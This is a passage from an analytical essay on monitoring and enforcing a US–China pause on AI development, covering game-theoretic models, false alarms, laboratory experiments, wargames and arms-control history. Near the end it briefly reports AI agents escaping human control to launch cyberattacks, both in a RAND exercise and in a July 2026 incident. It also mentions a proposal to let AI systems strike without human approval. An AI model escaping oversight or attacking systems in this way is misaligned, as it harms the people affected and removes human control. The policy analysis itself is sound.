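Stopping a breakout from succeeding is much more expensive. If the leader will tolerate only a 10% chance of success, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each state 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. The highest rate both states would pay for is 0.0556 findings a month, which leaves a breakout with a 51% chance of success. They would both accept the 10% limit only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

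Deterrence is enough if the rival has the payoffs in the table and calculates correctly. But a government can't observe how much its rival values a breakout. If the rival valued it at 5 instead of 3.2, deterring it would require at least a 62.5% chance of detection, and the two states would not pay for detection that reliable.

The threshold also assumes that a cheating state gains nothing if its rival finds out in time. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that slowing the United States "could be a goal in itself", so a secret project might benefit China even if it never won. If a cheating state kept enough of a head start to get a payoff of 1.5 after detection instead of 1.0, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 41%. With a payoff of 2.0, it would rise to 58%.

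Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States was then negotiating with the Soviet Union. The assessment separated three problems: collecting information, judging whether any cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

### Trust in a monitored agreement

Monitoring does not remove the need for trust, because mutual racing remains stable in Gan's game even after both states have paid for monitoring. A state that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too. If it complies, it gets 1.0 when proof of the cheating arrives in time and 0.6 when it does not, so it does worse on average.

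Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and the confidence formula for trust dilemmas shows how much trust the states still need. The table applies this formula to Gan's payoffs at the start of the pause.

| Findings per month | Chance of detection in 12 months | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0319 | 32% | 1.64 | 100% |
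| 0.0450 | 42% | 1.29 | 52% |
| 0.0556 | 49% | 1.00 | 36% |

Both states would prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating. But with only that much monitoring, a state is indifferent between complying and cheating even if it is certain that its rival will comply, so the slightest doubt makes racing the better choice. If the states spend more on monitoring, each can trust its rival less and still comply, up to the point where the monitoring costs as much as they gain from the agreement.

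How bad betrayal is affects how confident each state must be in the other, but it doesn't affect either of the two bounds as long as betrayal is worse than racing. If the betrayed state got −5 instead of 0.6, each state would need to be about 89% sure of the other even with the most monitoring that both would pay for. An agreement can therefore pass both of Gan's tests and still fail because one government is too afraid of misjudging the other.

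*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing companies and reaches a related result. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot reliably see who has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first.

### Why the agreement weakens with time

The two states freeze their models but keep adding chips, and in Gan's scenario their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each state's potential research speed doubles every year. Because the models are frozen, a follower that starts cheating later faces the same gap in capability, but it can close that gap faster.

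| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the window for detecting a breach falls to 6.89 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, although neither side's models had changed.

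The date moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

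If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is still working at month 31.8. After that, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would help without changing how fast the follower could catch up. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. The same proportional cut to the game's assumed 10% chance raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and more monitoring becomes worthwhile for both states, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The states would also have to verify the safety research, but some of the benefit would remain as long as this added less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

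Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, longer than any period in the table. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises it for letting compute build up. The essay estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, or a day if it broke down in 2040. Detecting a breach within several days could then be too late, whereas two years into the pause Gan's follower still needs almost six months.

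Freezing the number of chips as well would stop Gan's window from shrinking. Forethought leans towards starting this way and letting software improve slowly. It argues that governments could later allow more chips but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres already built. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects. In *additional research for plan a*, a follow-up to the proposal, the AI Futures Project says its plan expands compute because secret projects can copy new algorithms but not chips. It accepts that a limit on compute might be easier to enforce.

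Either way, a secret project would need chips that inspectors had not counted. A commenter on the same post quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that, before an agreement began, China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that investigators could not trace roughly a million chips to an owner. It concludes that hiding 100,000 advanced chips in one place would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

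### Rivals that are nearly equal

The agreement is harder to keep when neither state has a lead, because a lead gives a state some of its time to respond to a breach. In the next table, the follower is still six months behind but relies less on diffusion and more on its own research.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which both would cooperate |
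|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | Never |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

A follower's own research does not slow down as it closes the gap with the leader, and it speeds up as the follower's compute grows. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would cut the minimum window from 6.89 to 3.45 months and make possible an agreement that could not otherwise have begun.

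If the two states are also equal in capability, a state that cheats is ahead as soon as it starts. The outcome then depends on how large a lead it needs before the other can no longer respond. If a lead of six months' progress at full speed is decisive, no agreement works at the baseline cost. If the decisive lead is 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

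Unequal stakes can also shorten the agreement. In the main example, each state expects half the control over AI if they race, and cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gets less from cooperating and has more to gain by cheating, so cooperation lasts only until month 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, it lasts until month 25.7. Export controls may lengthen the response window by slowing the follower's research, but also make cheating more tempting if they reduce what the follower expects from an agreement.

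### Whether the betrayed state would respond

Detection deters a state from cheating only if that state expects its rival to act on what it finds. In Gan's main example, the rival gets a payoff of 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. But this depends on how dangerous a race would be. In the simulations behind the example, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both states race from the start, twice the 40% used in the game.

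When Gan uses the simulated risks, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join such a dangerous race. The follower can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation works only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, in which racing carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately. But the states then gain so little from cooperating that, at the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

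Fear of catastrophe makes mutual restraint more attractive, but it also makes each state less willing to punish a breach by racing. When racing is very dangerous, a threat of a less dangerous response, such as trade sanctions, might be more believable, though sanctions would not restore the betrayed state's position.

Plan A relies on a harsher response, in which each side could destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States cheated, China could attack American data centres, but it would then lose its own, and the United States might already have copied its new models elsewhere. Presidents and public opinion might also have changed since the agreement began. The essay suggests letting highly reliable AI systems strike without human approval if they detect a breach. That would make the threat more credible but leave nobody to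 question a false alarm.

### What the numbers rest on

The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast, because Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The way the window shrinks has a firmer basis. It depends only on compute growing while both sides' models do not improve, and it holds under every change to the assumptions that leaves any window at all. For example, doubling the length of a full-speed race from 18 to 36 months moves the last month of cooperation only from 18.9 to 19.1.

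In the game, every finding is true and both states accept it. Real monitoring would sometimes indicate a breach that hadn't happened, and a state that restarted in response would end the agreement by mistake. More sensors could therefore make an agreement less stable as well as harder to cheat on.

The cost of monitoring includes resources but not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. Suppose each state counted that risk as a loss of 0.5, a third of what it gains from cooperating. It would then support monitoring that produces at most 0.037 findings a month, and the minimum window would rise from 6.89 to 10.3 months. Cooperation would end before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

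The model also treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But in Gan's own simulation, even if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. So the breach is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's military or data centres. Governments that doubt this have less reason to cheat or to fear cheating.

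The game covers one review date at a time. In a longer relationship, the prospect of losing the benefits of future cooperation would help deter a state from cheating. Gan expects repeated renewals to make agreement easier but does not model them.

### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Monitoring an agreement would also show each state how advanced its rival was. This knowledge can be harmful, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology without any agreement to stop. Each state chooses how much of its research capability to give up for safety. Giving up more lowers the chance of a disaster that would hit both states, but also lowers the state's own chance of winning.

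The result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage improves a state's chance of winning. In the main example, capability runs from 0 to 1.44. When decisiveness is 1, a state that leads by 0.1 after safety is subtracted from capability has a 52% chance of winning. That chance rises to 65% when decisiveness is 6 and 88% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

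Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations:

- **Neither state knows even its own capability.** This is always at least as safe as when each knows only its own. A state that can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race is reluctant to do so.
- **Each knows only its own capability.** Weak states take the most risk, because they expect to be behind.
- **Both capabilities are public.** States that are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little chance and the stronger one can afford to be careful. States that are close together cut back on safety.

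In their example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The danger is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. The leader's level of safety, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, is then the gap in capability divided by the leader's aversion to losing, up to a maximum of 1. If that aversion is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 takes full precautions, a leader ahead by 0.09 has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, and two equal states take no precautions.

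Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed Washington that a close rival had overtaken it, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

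These cases are weak evidence because the authors chose them to illustrate the model and each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, had far less capacity to build nuclear weapons than the superpowers did.

Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence can encourage restraint. In their model, such doubt makes a mutual pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side can be confident of winning a race. When both are sure that superintelligence is possible, the side that is behind can become desperate and the one ahead overconfident.

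AI development may have become more decisive since Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023. They cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and they associated high decisiveness with the last stages of a race, when researchers know what they have to build. If the leading companies are now as close to automating AI research as their employees suggest, public knowledge that the United States and China were nearly level could make an open race more dangerous.

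This is not an argument against inspecting an agreement, because the model contains no agreement. The paper notes that information plays a different role when states can make their own restraint depend on the other's. Still, it matters which facts inspectors pass on. A rival can judge compliance from proof that a data centre is not training a new model. Sharing the test scores of the models inside would also reveal how close the two sides are, and both would enter the race with that knowledge if the agreement then collapsed.

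Inspectors could try to confirm compliance while revealing little else. But a state also needs to estimate how quickly its rival could catch up, because that determines how much time it has to respond to a breach. If it doesn't know, it has to plan for the shortest time it thinks plausible and may pay for more monitoring than it needs.

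## False alarms and accidents: models, laboratory games and simulated crises

Gan's game leaves out false alarms and accidents. A false alarm is evidence that points to a breach when there has been none, as when analysts mistake a data centre serving customers for one training a new model. An accident is a real violation that the government did not order. For example, a company might exceed a limit on training because its engineers miscounted its chips. In both cases, the rival sees much the same thing as it would if the government were cheating, so a mistake can end the agreement even when both states want restraint.

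### How much one alarm proves

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that inspectors review each state every three months. A cheating state sets off an alarm in 80% of reviews, and an honest state does so in 2%. Before the review, the rival thinks there is a 5% chance that the state is cheating.

In 1,000 such cases, 50 states are cheating and 40 of them set off an alarm. The other 950 are honest, but 19 of them also set off an alarm. So 40 of the 59 alarms are real, and one alarm raises the rival's suspicion from 5% to about 68%. Nearly a third of first alarms are false, even though the system wrongly flags an honest state only once in 50 reviews. If a second alarm follows, and its errors are independent of the first's, suspicion rises to about 99%.

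These figures depend heavily on how suspicious the rival was to begin with.

| Suspicion before any alarm | After one alarm | After two alarms | After an alarm and then a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 94% | 8% |
| 5% | 68% | 99% | 30% |
| 20% | 91% | 99.8% | 67% |

A government that initially put the chance of cheating at 1% would think a first alarm was probably false. One that started at 20% would still think its rival was probably cheating, even after a second review found nothing. Trust therefore matters even in a closely monitored agreement, because governments interpret inspectors' findings in light of what they already believe.

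In the middle case, one alarm leaves a state only 32% confident that its rival is complying. In Gan's game, each state needs at least 36% confidence even with the most monitoring that both would pay for, so a single alarm could restart the race. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, 11% is enough and the agreement would survive.

### When an alarm should end the agreement

Suppose the two governments decide that any alarm ends the agreement. Over five years, inspectors carry out 20 reviews of each state, or 40 in all. If both states comply throughout, the chance that no review produces a false alarm is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so there is about a 55% chance that the agreement ends even though neither state has cheated.

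If the agreement ends only after two alarms in a row against the same state, it survives about 98.5% of the time when every state complies. But inspectors are then less likely to catch a real breach, and take longer to do so. The table assumes that cheating starts just after a review. It also includes a third rule, under which inspectors follow up any alarm a month later with a different kind of check that has the same error rates.

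| What ends the agreement | Honest agreement lasts five years | Breach caught within 6 months | Breach caught within 12 months | Average time to catch a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 45% | 96% | 99.8% | 3.8 months |
| Two alarms in a row | 98.5% | 64% | 90% | 8.4 months |
| One alarm and a failed follow-up check | 98.4% | 64% | 95% | 5.7 months |

The delay matters more as the response window shrinks. Two years into the pause in Gan's main example, the window is 5.74 months. The second rule needs two quarterly alarms, which take at least six months, so it could never catch a breach in time. The follow-up check could catch one by month four.

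Inspectors could also hold reviews every month. There would then be 120 chances for a false alarm over five years, so an agreement that ended at the first alarm would have only a 9% chance of lasting that long. If it ended only after two alarms in a row, that chance would be about 95%, and inspectors would catch a breach after 2.8 months on average.

All the figures for two alarms assume that errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. Analysts who misread a new cooling plant as a sign of secret training in March may misread it again in June. A bug in the software that counts chips will produce the same wrong total until someone fixes it. Suppose that half of all false alarms recur at the next review. Two alarms in a row would then raise suspicion from 5% to 77%, instead of 99%, and the quarterly agreement would survive five years of honest conduct about 69% of the time, instead of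 98.5%. If false alarms always recurred, the second alarm would add no evidence of cheating.

Missed breaches can also share a cause. A state that hides a data centre from one review will probably hide it from the next, so four reviews are less likely to find it than the table suggests. The kind of second check therefore matters more than the number of checks. A site visit, or a comparison of the site's electricity records with its declared work, would be less likely to miss what a satellite analyst missed.

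### Retaliating for good, or for a while

An agreement doesn't have to end when one side retaliates. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and each can respond to what the other did before. The prospect of future cooperation can give players a reason to cooperate now, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

The harshest response is grim trigger, which means cooperating until the first apparent breach and never again. It deters cheating well and does no harm if nobody makes mistakes. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) calculate the harm when players do make them in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In their game, each signal about a player's choice is wrong 10% of the time, and there is a 90% chance of another round. With two players, at least one signal is wrong in 19% of rounds. If unbroken cooperation is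 worth 1 and unbroken defection 0, two players who both use grim trigger and see all the signals get an average of only 0.37.

Players can lose less by punishing for a limited time. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price may fall because a member cheated or because demand was weak. When it falls below a set level, all the firms compete for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

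In their model, nobody cheats, and weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but have to punish anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

The formula of Aoyagi and colleagues extends to temporary punishment. Let δ be the chance of another round, q the chance of at least one bad signal in a round of honest play, and T the number of rounds of punishment. The average payoff is

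(1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − q) − δ^(T+1) q).

With δ at 0.9 and q at 0.19, this gives:

| Response to a bad signal | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never cooperate again | 0.37 |
| Stop cooperating for three rounds | 0.68 |
| Stop cooperating for one round | 0.85 |

One round is enough to deter cheating in this game. A player who cheats gains 0.36 immediately but raises the chance of punishment from 19% to 91%, which lowers their payoff by 0.55 on average.

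Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, also punishes briefly, but one mistake can set off a long run of retaliation. If A wrongly thinks that B has defected, A defects in the next round. B then copies that defection, and the two take turns punishing each other until another error breaks the pattern. In a long enough game, each cooperates only half the time, however rare the errors are.

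Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after a bad signal. In the game with 10% errors, two players who each ignored a third of bad signals at random would cooperate in about 86% of rounds. But Aoyagi and colleagues' equations imply that if one player ignores more than about 63% of bad signals, the other gains by cheating. Players must also choose unpredictably which signals to ignore, or a cheat could wait for a round in which a bad signal would be ignored.

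Forgiveness also has drawbacks in Gan's game. If each state ignored a third of findings, deterring a breach would take 50% more monitoring, and cooperation would end about 13 months earlier.

*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a general limit on how strong the incentive to cooperate can be. The limit depends on how much players discount the future, how precise the monitoring is and how much payoffs vary while they cooperate. When monitoring is poor, a government that thinks little beyond the next election is therefore harder to keep in compliance than a more patient one.

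Temporary punishment works better in an AI agreement when its effects can be reversed. In a repeated game, each round starts from the same position, but a state that punishes a rival by resuming training for three months keeps the new model afterwards. Both sides may then be closer to the systems they wanted to prevent and have less time to respond. Suspending chip sales, withholding shared benefits or temporarily adding inspections would be easier to reverse. These measures might be too weak against a state determined to break out of the agreement, so the agreement would also need a stronger response to confirmed breaches.

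Green and Porter's solution would also be politically difficult. A government would have to punish a state it believed was probably innocent, and then stop on schedule even if its own public had become convinced that the state was guilty.

### Laboratory games with accidents

The mathematics shows which strategies could work, but not whether people would choose them. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested this with 384 volunteers at Harvard in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). A computer paired the volunteers anonymously to play a prisoner's dilemma, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. Cooperating meant giving up something to give the partner a larger benefit.

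In most sessions, the computer reversed one in eight moves at random. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but they saw their partner's move only after any reversal. An error that turned cooperation into defection resembles an accident, because the other player was actually harmed and couldn't tell whether the defection was deliberate.

People cooperated more when they stood to gain more from it. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, always defecting was the only stable strategy, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. When the benefit was 2 to 4 times the cost, cooperation could be stable, and people cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. These figures come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

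The experimenters also varied the error rate, with the benefit fixed at four times the cost.

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Occasional errors did not visibly reduce cooperation, because players made allowances for them. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was a mistake. With an error rate of 1 in 16, an estimated 42% of players waited for three defections in a row before retaliating, and another 24% waited for two. At an error rate of 1 in 8, cooperation was lower despite players' patience.

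Players could also gain by waiting before they retaliated. With the higher error rate and the largest benefit, those who retaliated once after two defections in a row could expect about 30 points a game, against 24 for grim trigger and 21 for always defecting. But when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, always defecting earned the most, so forgiveness is a good policy only when both sides gain enough from the agreement.

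Some players reported trying to exploit the errors by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame the computer. This was too rare to show up clearly in the estimates. Defecting once at the start and then playing patiently would have earned slightly more than playing patiently throughout, but nobody seems to have used this strategy.

A more worrying group, 16% of players even with the largest benefit, defected in more than 85% of all their rounds. Always defecting makes sense for someone who expects everyone else to do it, and these players cooperated too rarely to find out that they were wrong. Meeting a cooperative partner did not make them more likely to cooperate in the next game. A government convinced that its rival will cheat could stay convinced in the same way, because it would never try the agreement that might change its mind.

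Another team later repeated the experiment successfully, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

### Laboratory games with false alarms

Aoyagi and colleagues studied mistaken observations instead of accidental moves. Their 206 participants at New York University played with a 90% chance of another round, under one of three kinds of monitoring:

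- **Perfect:** each player saw the other's actual choice.
- **Public:** signals were wrong 10% of the time, but both players saw the signals about both of them.
- **Private:** signals were wrong equally often, and each player saw only the signal about the other.

Public monitoring resembles a joint inspection body that gives both governments the same report, while private monitoring is closer to each government relying on its own spies and satellites. Private monitoring is harder to manage in theory, because when one player retaliates against a false alarm, a partner who doesn't know about the alarm sees unprovoked cheating.

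| Monitoring | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | Share using strategies that tolerate a first bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Public, with errors | 58% | 55% | 48% |
| Private, with errors | 46% | 47% | 51% |

Surprisingly, private monitoring did not destroy cooperation, and many players found simple ways to cope with it. An estimated 20% kept a running count of good and bad signals and defected only when the bad ones outnumbered the good. Another 10% waited for three bad signals in a row before defecting permanently. In the journal version, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the harm done by errors.

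These results give only weak support to shared inspection reports, because the gap between 58% under public monitoring and 46% under private monitoring could be due to chance. Evidence from real cartels, which had more money at stake, also supports them. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on companies that secretly fixed the prices of citric acid, lysine and vitamins, and went to great lengths to share their sales figures.

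Players may also have been too forgiving. To deter cheating, a player who considers only the latest signal must be about 37 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a bad signal than after a good one. On average, players were 25 points less likely to cooperate after a bad signal with public monitoring and 30 points less likely with private monitoring. These averages understate the deterrent if players also remember earlier rounds, as many did. Still, a state that wanted to cheat might notice how rarely its rival reacted.

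Knowing the other side's intentions seems to help a great deal. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber in which the computer again reversed some moves, but players could see what their partners had meant to do and mostly ignored the accidental outcomes. Governments can't see each other's intentions directly, but a state could provide some evidence of its own by reporting an accident before its rival discovered it and letting inspectors examine the records.

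### From university volunteers to governments

The laboratory results are good evidence that people don't automatically treat one bad sign as proof of bad faith, but much weaker evidence that a government would be equally patient over AI, because the players lost so little by being wrong. In the Harvard game, a player who cooperated with a defector lost about seven cents in that round. The loss was the same each time, so players could wait for a second or third defection while losing little. The harm from a breach of an AI agreement can grow over time, and the betrayed state might not get another chance to respond.

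The players also knew the exact error rate. Officials would have to estimate it for a monitoring system that had never detected a real breach, and a cheating government would have an incentive to persuade them that false alarms were common. Harvard's volunteers spent an average of 1.3 seconds on each move. A government would have more time and expert advice, but also allies, political opponents and a press that might learn of the alarm.

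Not all of these differences make collapse more likely. Governments can talk to each other, which the anonymous players could not do, and can ask for another inspection before they respond. The experiments are therefore most useful for comparing rules. They suggest that an agreement should ensure that officials know how often to expect false alarms and that both sides have the same information.

### Simulated AI crises

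Simulation exercises add the political detail that laboratory games leave out. The longest-running one on AI races is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers first developed at Oxford and Cambridge. Two teams usually represent states and two represent technology companies. In each turn, every team commits to up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among different AI technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out what happens and updates each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power.

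*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games that facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. International agreements emerged repeatedly, and so did challenges to their robustness. Two other recurring themes were the importance of cybersecurity and unexpected crises that changed the course of AI development. Both could strain an agreement, because a team that steals its rival's models can benefit from research it has promised not to do, and a sudden crisis can change how far a promise can be trusted.

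The evidence comes from a structured interview with three senior facilitators about the patterns they had noticed. This is a reasonable way to learn what can go wrong, but a poor basis for estimating how often deals form or fail. The finding that races are destabilising is also partly a result of the game's design, since the game puts players in conditions that resemble a race and is intended in part to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

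A game in Paris shows how quickly players can escalate. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' choice is evidence of how informed people behave under pressure, but the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement, and a different moderator might have ruled otherwise.

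RAND's exercises examine more closely how a government might reach its decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They first received intelligence that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

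Participants disagreed about what to do largely because they disagreed about the danger. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. People who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

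The last point matters for false alarms because the belief that makes officials most afraid of a breach also makes them least willing to wait for a second check. Participants had to judge whether technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. An agreement could help by settling the follow-up procedure in advance, when nobody is under pressure to skip it.

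Robot Insurgency, another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, began with a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a far smaller scale in July 2026. RAND ran the exercise four times, and participants found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could decide on an international response. Responsibility would be even harder to establish during an AI agreement, because the victim would have to work out whether the rival had lost control of a permitted system, lost control of a forbidden one, or ordered the attack and called it an accident.

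Role-playing experts understand the institutions better than university volunteers do, and they can reveal options or missing information that a formal model leaves out. But they do not bear the political or military consequences of a bad choice. In the RAND exercises, they played only the American side, so there was no Chinese team to surprise them by making an offer or misreading one of theirs.

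Individual players also affect the result. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that running a game several times and averaging the results removes some, but never all, of the players' quirks. Six runs are too few to estimate reliably how often groups would choose to race. If 61% of all such groups would race, there would still be about a 5% chance that six in a row would do so.

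Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency both begin with a crisis rather than an agreement the players want to keep. A better test of false alarms would put separate American and Chinese teams in a working agreement, tell them how often the monitoring is wrong, and then give some of them an alarm when nobody has cheated. Organisers could repeat the test with different rules for responding to alarms and count how many agreements survived.

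## The arms control record: what inspection achieved and what it exposed

Past arms agreements show how governments act when the stakes are real, which laboratory games cannot. Such agreements have been rare, although rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. The usual explanation for this rarity is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, object that a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They think states often refuse to do so because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

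### Enough openness to reassure, too much to be safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B might secretly arm, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step, such as attacking B or building up its own forces. B can then invest in arms, which is costly and may fail. If the investment succeeds, the balance of power shifts permanently, and A sees the shift immediately. Before that, A might not notice the investment, but is more likely to if B admits inspectors.

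Under an arms control agreement, state A rewards state B's restraint with better terms and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. B complies if it expects to lose more by being caught than it would gain by arming. Monitoring therefore has to be better when B could arm quickly or when the new weapons would matter greatly. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter B the transparency requirement. If A's own spies and satellites can meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

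If the other side can't otherwise tell whether B is arming, B has to open up to inspectors. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn whether B was arming and nothing else, however tempting the weapons were. With perfect monitoring, B would get no more of a head start by cheating than it would have had without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race for as long as B complied.

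When state A inspects state B, its inspectors also learn where a base is vulnerable or how few shells are in the depot. The more A learns, the better it would do in a war, until it would rather use the information than keep the agreement. The security requirement is that B's openness stay below that point. No agreement is possible if A needs more openness to be reassured than B can safely allow.

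Inspection reduces the inspecting state's need to trust the state it inspects, but it can increase the inspected state's need to trust the inspecting state. Coe and Vaynman write that sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary, because the inspecting state would see any cheating immediately. The inspected state, however, still has to rely on the other not to exploit what its inspectors find.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

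After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it went on obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both guarded him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was backing plots to overthrow Saddam at the time. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with the plotters. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

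American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The refusals were misleading, because an honest government with other secrets had as much reason to refuse as a cheating one. The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motive. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off, but that is less certain, because a US government that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed.

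Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore had no inspections. Aircraft were much harder to check, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers.

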